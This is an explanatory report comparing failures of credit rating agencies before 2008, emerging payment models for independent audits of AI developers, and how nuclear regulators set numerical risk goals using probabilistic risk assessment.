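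Both errors follow from the agencies' assumptions about house prices. While prices rise, a borrower who can't pay can sell the house or take out a new loan, so few loans default and the defaults look unrelated. When prices fall across the country, borrowers everywhere lose these options at once, so defaults become both more common and more correlated. Ospina and Uhlig found that each extra percentage point of decline in local house prices from 2006 to 2009 was associated with additional losses of about half a percent of a security's principal.

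Fitch's staff knew how much their model depended on house prices. Coval and colleagues reproduce an investment firm's account of a March 2007 conference call in which Fitch's representatives were asked what would happen if house prices stayed flat for a long time. The representatives replied that their model "would start to break down". They said that if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for a long time, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

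In 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime securities could be downgraded if growth in house prices merely slowed to 5 percent, as Cordell and colleagues point out. Mortgage CDOs consisted largely of such securities, so the CDOs' AAA ratings depended on a housing boom continuing.

Some commentators blamed the mathematics. In 2009 the magazine *Wired* presented the Gaussian copula as the formula that killed Wall Street. MacKenzie and Spears think this claim needs qualifying (*'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, 2013). The unpublished check supports them, because the specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 used the simplest form of the same formula. They applied it to the mortgages, whereas the official procedure applied it to letter ratings that other analysts had assigned. Business pressure may have made the ratings worse, but even without it the official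 procedure would have produced far too many AAA ratings.

It is less clear that anyone could have found the right inputs in 2006. Heitfield tested how well an agency could estimate the risk of a senior tranche whose true chance of default was 0.91 percent a year. Heitfield generously assumed that the agency knew the correlation and the losses after default exactly and had records for an unlimited number of loans, so it had to estimate only how often the loans defaulted. With five years of records, 90 percent of its estimates for the tranche fell between 0.03 and 3.50 percent, or from about AA+ to below B on Fitch's scale. With 30 years, the range was still 0.34 to 1.81 percent.

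Records of more loans would not have helped, because all loans in a given year are exposed to the same economy. Following a million mortgages for five years shows precisely how they performed in those years' economic conditions, but not how they would perform in a sixth year. Subprime lending had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans on record had never been through a national fall in house prices. An estimate that reflected this uncertainty would have had a very wide margin of error, which the AAA rating could not show.

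## Does it matter who pays for the grade?

Wrong assumptions about house prices could have produced the failed AAA ratings without bad faith. But the banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. This issuer-pays model made some ratings more generous. It probably explains only a small part of the 2008 losses, because the agencies' models were already so far wrong.

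### How issuers came to pay

Rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began to charge the issuers, meaning the companies, governments and banks that sell the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share copies of a rating manual instead of buying it. An agency paid by issuers can publish its ratings for free, so anyone can use and criticise them. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, counts this as a key benefit of charging issuers.

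According to the US Department of Justice, Moody's told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in 2003 that its business model had "two intrinsic conflicts of interest". Issuers paid for the ratings, and they also supplied some of the information behind them. Moody's gave its managing directors targets for both market share and rating quality, and in many cases left them to balance the two.

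Issuers were willing to pay for ratings because many investors needed them to satisfy financial rules. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) explains that the capital requirements of banks, insurers and brokers depended on ratings, and that pension funds faced similar limits on what they could buy. An investor who could not buy B-rated loans could buy an AAA tranche backed by a pool of the same loans. The tranche also paid more interest than a corporate bond with the same rating. An inflated AAA rating satisfied the rules as well as an accurate one.

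These rules don't explain why so much of the market was rated AAA in particular. Money market funds, for example, could hold securities from any of the top three rating categories, yet typically 70 to 85 percent of a structured deal was AAA, and AA tranches were scarce. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that investors may have sorted securities into rough categories and treated only AAA as riskless.

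### Shopping for a rating

In rating shopping, an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most favourable rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how easy this was for CDOs. Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

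Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer publishes only the highest of the three ratings, that rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. If investors insist on two ratings and go by the lower one, the issuer will leave out the lowest of the three, and investors will rely on the middle one, which is right on average. But a second rating doesn't help if all the agencies make the same mistake about house prices.

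Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities. Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. Those rated only by S&P did worse than those rated only by Moody's or Fitch. But more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, which made them less prone to shopping. They conclude that a main cause of the failure was overreliance on models that neglected nationwide correlation, though they describe their evidence for this as anecdotal.

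This comparison can show whether issuers picked the most lenient agency, although tranches with one rating may also have been riskier for other reasons. If all the agencies relaxed their standards together to keep up with each other, single and multiple ratings would both be inflated, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

Mandel argues that the market partly corrects for ratings shopping, citing a 2019 study that found investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. The higher yield protects investors who are free to choose, but it makes these bonds more attractive to investors who must satisfy a rating rule, because they yield more than other bonds with the same rating.

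### When the rating exceeded the model

Griffin and Tang had records from one of the three major agencies for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model implied. The difference was in the issuer's favour 84 percent of the time. On average, the AAA share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied.

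The agency made the biggest adjustments to the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed an average of 42.6 percent of a CDO to be rated AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 percent. In the top fifth, the CDOs were 85.3 percent AAA with almost no adjustment.

The agency also applied a looser default standard than the one it stated. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the stated AAA limit for the chance of default, and more than nine in ten met only the AA limit. Around April 2007, most new CDOs began to meet the AAA limit exactly. The looser standard added about 2.7 percent to the AAA share, less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

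The study compares an agency's ratings with its own model, so a mistake in the model, such as too low a default correlation, can't explain the gap between them. The gap must come from adjustments the agency made outside the model. Favourable facts that the model left out could have justified these adjustments, but neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained them. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, which should not have happened if the analysts had been using good information. The study doesn't establish the analysts' motives. Pressure to win business fits the pattern, but so does a sincere habit of treating it as normal for about 70 percent of a CDO to be rated AAA.

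As a rough example, if 75 percent of a CDO was rated AAA but only 63 percent would have qualified under the model, adjustments could account for the other 12 percentage points.

| Loss on the whole CDO | AAA investors' loss at 75% AAA | AAA investors' loss at 63% AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 5% | 0% |
| 84% | 79% | 75% |

The smaller loss is the top of the range that Cordell and colleagues estimated for CDOs issued up to 2003, and the larger is their estimate for CDOs issued in 2007. Following the model would have fully protected AAA investors from the smaller loss, but they would still have lost most of their money in the larger one.

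### The easier Aaa target at Moody's

The clearest evidence of commercial pressure comes from Moody's 2017 settlement. According to an internal memo from March 2004, Moody's "may not be able to compete" for CDOs built on credit default swaps if it kept its Aaa standard. A month later, a committee allowed analysts to use an easier target for some of these CDOs, with no formal announcement planned, as recorded in the minutes.

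The new target was the geometric mean of the expected losses allowed for Aaa and for Aa1, one notch lower. The ten-year limits were 0.0055 and 0.055 percent, and their geometric mean is 0.017 percent, so an Aaa tranche could now have about three times the expected loss in the published table. By 2005, Moody's had extended the easier target to CDOs that held actual bonds. In 2006, it let each structured finance group choose between the published target, the geometric mean and the ordinary average, which was easier still.

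Moody's did have a technical argument for the easier target. The committee thought the Aaa target was far stricter than the others relative to historical corporate defaults, and it called the change "certainly ad hoc" but apparently justified. The secrecy is harder to defend. Many of the banks selling CDOs knew about the easier target, but Moody's published nothing to tell the wider market. In May 2007, Moody's began to correct for it when rating new CDOs backed by these Aaa tranches, though investors still had not heard about it. Moody's dropped the easier target in November 2008, again without telling the public.

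These documents are strong evidence that competition influenced the standard. But even the easier target allowed only a tiny loss, so the easing can't explain much of the damage.

Commercial pressure may have done more harm through the inputs to the copula model. While Moody's was developing new correlation figures in 2004, an analyst warned senior managers that the company would get no business from certain banks unless its requirements were compatible with S&P's. When Moody's then tested its proposed figures on four CDOs, the two backed by mortgage securities were rated safer than under the old method, one about the same, and one made of other CDOs riskier. In February 2005, managers wrote that the new figures for asset-backed securities had apparently "made us more competitive".

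This makes it hard to divide the blame between honest error and the wish to win business. An analyst with little data and a range of defensible correlations could sincerely prefer the one that also kept the clients. In the agencies' defence, the SEC examined more than two million emails and, as Griffin and Tang acknowledge, the evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing messages. Mandel adds that neither the settlement with Moody's nor a similar one with S&P in 2015 rested on enough evidence for a finding of fraud. On the best reading of the evidence, mistaken models caused most of the failure, and competition made the agencies slower to look for mistakes that favoured their clients.

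### What changed after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and told the SEC to study other ways of paying for ratings. A regulator now examines the rating agencies every year and can revoke their licences, but issuers still pay for the ratings. The Federal Reserve also relied on ratings in 2020 to decide which corporate bonds it could buy during the pandemic.

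Mandel argues for keeping the issuer-pays model because the alternatives have conflicts too. If investors paid, they would want cautious ratings before buying a bond, because a lower rating means a higher yield. After buying it, they would want agencies to be slow to downgrade it. If a public body assigned agencies to bonds at random for a fixed fee, issuers couldn't shop for high ratings, but an agency would get the same amount of work whether its ratings were excellent or just adequate. The body would also have to decide which agencies were good enough, while those agencies were rating the government's own debt. These are reasonable objections to a simple lottery, but they are weaker against a lottery that gives more work to agencies with better records, although judging a record takes a full cycle of boom and recession.

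The reforms are hard to evaluate because the new rules covered all the major agencies at once, leaving no comparison group, and American house prices have not collapsed nationwide again. The dispute over private credit suggests that the old problem has at least partly moved there. State regulators still base the capital an American insurer needs partly on ratings. In November 2025, Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, warned that insurers were shopping among small agencies for ratings of private loans and compared this to the subprime market in 2007. The research on understated risk that The Royal Gazette reported supports his warning. Many of the loans have not been through a long recession, so their default record is not yet enough to tell whether he is right. Many of the ratings are also private, which removes the public scrutiny that Mandel relies on to keep agencies honest.

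### Who would pay an AI auditor?

AI developers and governments are now choosing a payment model for audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. An audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence its findings deserve, not how safe the company is.

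AI evaluators currently get their money from philanthropy and from the developers they assess. The proposal warns that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may approve systems without real scrutiny. Its safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors". It lists insurers, regulators, customers and an industry levy as other possible funding sources, but recommends none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

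An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be under pressure from them, because they take part voluntarily and decide who gets confidential access to their models. It may hesitate to publish a finding that could lead a developer to deny it access to the next model. A bond investor can at least study a company's public accounts, but an AI evaluator without confidential access can test only what the developer has released.

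*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that several current proposals would repeat the mistake of the credit ratings. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five such verifiers. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier, so a lenient one would get more business. Weil, one of the auditing proposal's many listed authors, would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, and it can hire the same specialists that a verifier would.

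Supporters of private verifiers reply that governments understand AI systems less well than the companies building them do, and that fixed rules quickly go out of date. Competing verifiers could update their standards faster, and the government could revoke the licence of any that were too lenient. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified the safety of electrical and other products for over a century and now gets its fees from manufacturers.

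On licensing, Weil argues that a government able to spot lenient verifiers would have enough expertise to do without them. This goes too far, since a regulator could repeat a random sample of audits, which takes the same skills but far fewer people. Weil's answer on Underwriters Laboratories is stronger. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and people who buy a toaster have a personal interest in its safety, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never chose to use it.

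Insurance also has a serious gap, which Weil acknowledges, because premiums don't reflect harm beyond what an insurer can pay. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm and a 0.01 percent chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $110 million a year. An insurer that can pay at most $10 billion expects to pay only $11 million a year, so a premium based on expected claims would reflect a tenth of the expected harm. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and governments to keep oversight of the most extreme risks. Premiums for the insurable part of the risk would still be useful, because an insurer that sets them too low loses money.

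Weil also cites the insurer-funded IIHS as an example of honest grading. But some carmakers still designed for its test, so changing who pays solves only the problem of lenient graders.

Another option is a single body funded by the whole industry, which would leave developers no rival grader to turn to. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider this reasonable but warn that industry funding could damage trust, as it did with credit ratings. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools but keep industry money out of writing the standards. They would also tie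 funding to model access in multi-year agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

### The first required and promised audits

Illinois's SB 315 was the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's safety framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the developer may pay the auditor but may not make payment depend on the results, and that neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but on their own they don't prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, and the hope of repeat business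 made rating agencies lenient.

The public will see only part of the result. A developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. An unannounced change of standard, like the one at Moody's, would be hard to spot from a summary.

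There may also be too few qualified auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Brundage and colleagues estimated that organizations dedicated to safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced AI.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This sets a deadline for part of an accord they signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the companies' controls work and for an independent committee of each board to receive the findings, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'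 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, should recognise the problem, because as chairman of the SEC he asked advisers whether another payment model would align rating agencies better with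 investors.

Some auditors want rules for their own protection. One auditor's Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. Moody's faced similar competitive pressure in 2004.

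## How do nuclear regulators turn risk into a numerical goal?

Many nuclear regulators publish a numerical risk target, whereas credit rating agencies avoid tying their letter grades to a probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep each reactor's core damage frequency, its estimated number of severe core accidents per year, below 1 in 10,000. Engineers check whether a plant meets that target using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often the plant will fail by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to failure.

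### From a goal in words to a number

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, covers the seven years of drafts and trials that followed. In August 1986, the agency adopted two qualitative goals. People should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

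The NRC added two quantitative objectives to judge whether plants meet these goals. Each allows nuclear power to add at most 0.1 percent to a risk people already face. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) sets out the arithmetic.

| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Person at risk | Average person within 1 mile | Average person within 10 miles |
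| Existing yearly risk | 5 in 10,000, from accidents of all kinds | 2 in 1,000, from all other causes |
| Share that nuclear power may add | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Maximum added yearly risk | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

In a community of 100,000 people, cancer would kill about 200 a year at this rate, and the objective would allow the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year.

The objectives are set relative to existing risks, so they would change if the NRC updated its figures for those risks. By 2022 the yearly risk of accidental death had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Using that figure would allow a plant to expose its neighbours to 36 percent more risk of prompt death. The cancer objective would become 30 percent stricter, because cancer deaths have fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. In practice, regulators still use the original figures.

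The estimated cancer risk also depends on the area chosen. A trial version from 1983 averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles. Travers (2000) points out in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that a larger area lowers the estimated risk, because it includes many people who would receive little radiation.

### Why core damage stands in for deaths

To estimate deaths, an analyst has to model the weather, the evacuation and the health effects of radiation. Regulators usually work with two simpler measures instead.

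For prompt deaths, regulators use the large early release frequency, which is the estimated yearly rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. NRC staff took a bad case from a probabilistic risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, in which a person close to the plant had a 3 percent chance of dying promptly. If such releases happen *F* times a year, that person's yearly risk is 0.03 × *F*. Setting this equal to the objective of 1 in 2 million gives an *F* of about 1 in 60,000, which the staff tightened to 1 in 100,000. White, who works for a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, considers this extremely cautious. Surry's estimated risk of prompt death from all releases combined was about a thirtieth of the objective.

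The NRC's advisory committee proposed the core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 in 1980 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting, without calculating it from deaths. The agency adopted it for trial in 1983, left it out of the 1986 policy, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The figure is consistent with the cancer objective of 1 in 500,000. Dividing 1 in 500,000 by 1 in 10,000 gives 0.02, so a plant that meets the core damage figure also meets the cancer objective as long as its accidents would, on average, give each person within 10 miles no more than a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer.

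The 1986 policy also suggested a guideline of fewer than one "large release" per million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up after concluding, by 1993, that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

### How PRA works

A PRA of a real plant covers thousands of components, but the method has only a few steps.

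1. **List what could start an accident**, such as a broken pipe, a power cut or an earthquake, and estimate how often each happens.
2. **Draw an event tree** for each of these. It follows the accident forward through the safeguards that should stop it, with a branch for success and a branch for failure at each one.
3. **Draw a fault tree** for each safeguard. It works backward from the safeguard's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.
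4. **Multiply the probabilities along each path**, then add up the paths that end in core damage.

Analysts can stop there or continue to releases of radioactive material and then to deaths.

Suppose that something interrupts an invented plant's normal cooling once a year. Its emergency system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw on the same water supply. The fault tree is:

**Emergency cooling fails** if

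- pump A fails **and** pump B fails, **or**
- the water supply fails.

Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the water supply fails. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the water supply once in 100,000. If the pumps fail independently, multiplying their probabilities gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. Because these probabilities are small, adding the water supply's 10 in a million gives the probability that emergency cooling fails, about 11 in a million.

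The event tree then shows what can happen after emergency cooling fails. The crew has a 90 percent chance of restoring cooling some other way before the core overheats. If they fail, the containment building has a 90 percent chance of preventing a large early release.

### When two pumps fail for one reason

This calculation is weakest where it multiplies the pumps' failure probabilities, because that assumes the pumps fail independently. Two pumps from the same factory may share a manufacturing defect, the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly, or one flood may disable both. Engineers call this common-cause failure, the counterpart of default correlation in finance.

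Suppose 5 percent of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both pumps.

- Both fail for the shared reason: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Both fail for separate reasons: (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000009
- Total: 0.0000509, or about once in 20,000 demands

If the pumps failed independently, both would fail together once in a million demands. Shared causes make a double failure about 50 times as likely. The next table shows the event tree calculation with and without shared causes.

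| Outcome | Independent pumps | 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling fails, but the crew saves the core | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 18,000 years |
| Core damage, no large early release | Once in 1 million years | Once in 180,000 years |
| Core damage and a large early release | Once in 9 million years | Once in 1.6 million years |

The 5 percent is hard to estimate because no plant has many double failures to learn from. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full PRA of commercial reactors, sometimes used the geometric mean of two extremes instead. For these pumps, the probability of a double failure is 1 in a million if they fail independently and 1 in 1,000 if they are completely dependent, so the geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. That is a reasonable guess, but it reflects the analyst's ignorance more than data on pump failures.

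### The 1975 study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites. Supporters of nuclear power welcomed the comparison, but critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the figures were much too uncertain to support it.

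In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method and wanted the NRC to use it more. But the group could not tell whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, and it was certain that the study had understated the margin of error, partly because of limited data and poor statistical work. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

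About ten weeks later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. By then, American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. If the study's estimate had been right for all of them, the chance of a core melt by that date would have been under 2.5 percent. This is a reason to suspect the estimate was too low, though a single accident can't prove it.

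Yet the Three Mile Island accident improved the reputation of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the 1975 study had found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. The accident involved both, so the study had identified the right kind of accident, even though its estimate of the total risk may have been wrong.

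Later work found that earlier risk estimates had been too low in some respects and too high in others. When the NRC reassessed reactor risk in a study of five plants, it reported that experience had revealed dangers less well recognised in 1975, including failures of coolant pump seals, hidden links between systems and common-cause failures. Experience had also revealed new ways to rescue a core during an accident.

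### Estimates against the historical record

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. How many core damage accidents they have had depends on who is counting.

| What to count | Number | Average rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors destroyed in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus four partial melts at Fermi 1 (US), Lucens (Switzerland) and Saint-Laurent (France, twice) | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

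Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, which is a reason to count all three reactors that melted at Fukushima. A statistician estimating how often accidents begin would count Fukushima once, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The four partial melts, some in small or experimental reactors, damaged much less fuel, but "core damage" does not obviously exclude them.

The record is compatible with the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, at least on the narrowest count. That rate would produce an average of two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and three or more about a third of the time. The record is not compatible with the much lower rates that operators often calculate. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 0.1 percent.

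Defenders of the low figures reply that the historical accident record is the wrong comparison. Chernobyl had a design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and operators everywhere have since changed their equipment and training. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. These are fair points, but each accident is excluded only after it happens. Few people in Japan's nuclear industry described its plants as unrepresentative before 2011. The American record also looks better because the count starts just after the country's one large accident.

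Even if we accept that starting date, 4,500 reactor-years without an accident only rule out rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000, the reactors would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. With about 95 reactors, that would take more than 300 years, so operating experience can discredit a very optimistic estimate but can't show that a plant meets the goal.

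### What Fukushima changed

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. One air-cooled generator in a separate building survived and kept two other reactors safe. Its survival is the standard argument for making backups varied as well as numerous.

*A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) blames the Fukushima Daiichi accident on a "safety myth", the belief that a plant that complies with the rules is completely safe. Japan had relied on fixed assumptions that did not account for rare, severe natural hazards, and had never fully brought probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into its mandatory rules. There were opportunities in 2008 to protect the plant against a larger tsunami, but the work was postponed.

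The accident also showed that goals set for one reactor at a time don't account for accidents that damage several at once. Suppose a site has three reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage. If they fail independently, all three will suffer core damage in the same year once in a trillion years on average. If only one shared hazard can damage them, and it always damages all three, this will happen once in 10,000 years. Each reactor's core damage frequency is the same in both cases. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey covering more than twenty regulators and technical bodies, reports that Fukushima increased interest in assessing whole sites, but that regulators have not yet settled how to define a goal for a whole site.

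Health objectives also leave out the damage from land contamination. Radiation from Fukushima had limited direct effects on health, as Zheng and colleagues note, but contamination kept residents out of their homes for years. A plant could meet both of the NRC's objectives and still carry a substantial risk of such an accident. NRC staff had raised a possible goal for land contamination in 1997 and 2000, and after Fukushima they asked the commissioners whether to give economic damage a larger role. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update the agency's cost-benefit guidance and leave the goals unchanged.

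### Why the goals are not limits

A plant that misses one of these numbers has not broken the law. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners looked at a sample of PRAs in which plants did better than the health objectives required, but still decided that the uncertainties were too large for licensing standards. In 2000 they told the staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, and *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) contains a draft that does so. The commissioners declined to issue the draft, preferring to wait for a larger revision, and the 1986 text remains in effect.

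Uncertainty is only part of the reason the NRC doesn't rely on risk estimates alone. Its safety goals leave out sabotage, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability. Probabilistic risk assessments also describe a plant's design better than the way its staff run it, so a badly managed plant could still have a very low risk estimate. American law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC judges this on design, construction, maintenance and compliance with its rules, with the risk estimate as one consideration among several.

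A binding number would also give operators a reason to adjust the calculation. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which utilities that must show a core damage frequency of 1 in a million tailor their PRAs, perhaps unconsciously, until the result matches. A PRA contains hundreds of debatable assumptions, and an engineer who chose the favourable option each time could change the total substantially without stating anything false.

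Goals without legal force can still affect what operators do. When the owner of a plant above the core damage benchmark asks to change its licence, the NRC expects the change to lower the risk or leave it the same. In 1998 the advisory committee suggested going further by adding an upper limit, above the existing goal, that would trigger immediate action. Travers replied that the rules already work in a similar way, because the NRC must order whatever adequate protection requires, and beyond that it generally has to show that a safety improvement is worth its cost. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the PRAs were valid and feared that the agency would use revised goals to relax its rules.

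The NRC faced the same argument again when it wrote Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors of any design. The staff's draft would have required applicants, for the first time, to prove that they met the health objectives, but the commissioners rejected this. Under the final rule of 2026, applicants propose their own measures of overall risk, which the NRC must accept, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. PRA becomes central to decisions such as emergency planning, but the NRC still says that the risk objectives are not a "real-time requirement", according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026).

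Other countries draw the line differently. The table gives some of the core damage frequencies that Gordon and colleagues collected.

| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Objective: 1 in 10,000 | No separate figure |
| Hungary | Limit: 1 in 10,000 | Limit: 1 in 100,000 |
| Switzerland | Limit: 1 in 10,000; objective: 1 in 100,000 | None listed |
| Finland | Objective: 1 in 100,000 | Limit: 1 in 100,000 |
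| Netherlands | Limit: 1 in 1 million | Limit: 1 in 1 million |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | No figure from the regulator | No figure from the regulator |

The Dutch limit is a hundred times stricter than the American objective, but that doesn't mean Dutch reactors are a hundred times safer, because the figures apply to estimates and countries include different hazards in those estimates. One French objective, for example, leaves out hazards such as earthquakes and floods, while India sets one limit for failures inside the plant and another that includes external hazards.

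Britain's nuclear regulator sets a level of risk that new facilities should not exceed and a lower objective. For a member of the public near a site, these are yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The law also requires operators to keep reducing risk, even below the objective, until the cost of a further improvement is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The regulator generally doesn't spend its own resources pressing for improvements once risk is below the objective.

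### Finding weak points instead of certifying a total

Many engineers who distrust PRA's totals still value it for comparing weaknesses. In the invented plant, shared causes account for 82 percent of emergency cooling failures. Adding a third identical pump would cut those failures by less than 2 percent if the shared causes disable all three pumps. Replacing one of the two pumps with a different design that shares none of the other's weaknesses would cut them by 82 percent.

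This advice holds even if the data are poor. Suppose the pumps and the water supply fail three times as often as the analyst thinks. The estimated total is then about a third of the true figure, which would matter a great deal to a regulator checking it against a limit. But shared causes still account for 80 percent of the failures, and a different pump is still the best purchase.

The NRC has used PRA in this way since 1988, when it asked every plant operator to search for the plant's particular vulnerabilities to severe accidents. Operators did not have to use PRA, but most did. The quality of the analyses varied, which was tolerable because the purpose was to find things to fix.

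Comparisons based on a PRA can also mislead if analysts left out a hazard or badly underestimated it. If they leave the tsunami out of the event trees, generators in a basement look as good as generators on a hill. A regulator also can't use a ranking to decide when a plant is safe enough to stop spending money on it. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee accepted that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but argued that the agency would make more consistent decisions with numerical goals and PRAs than without them.

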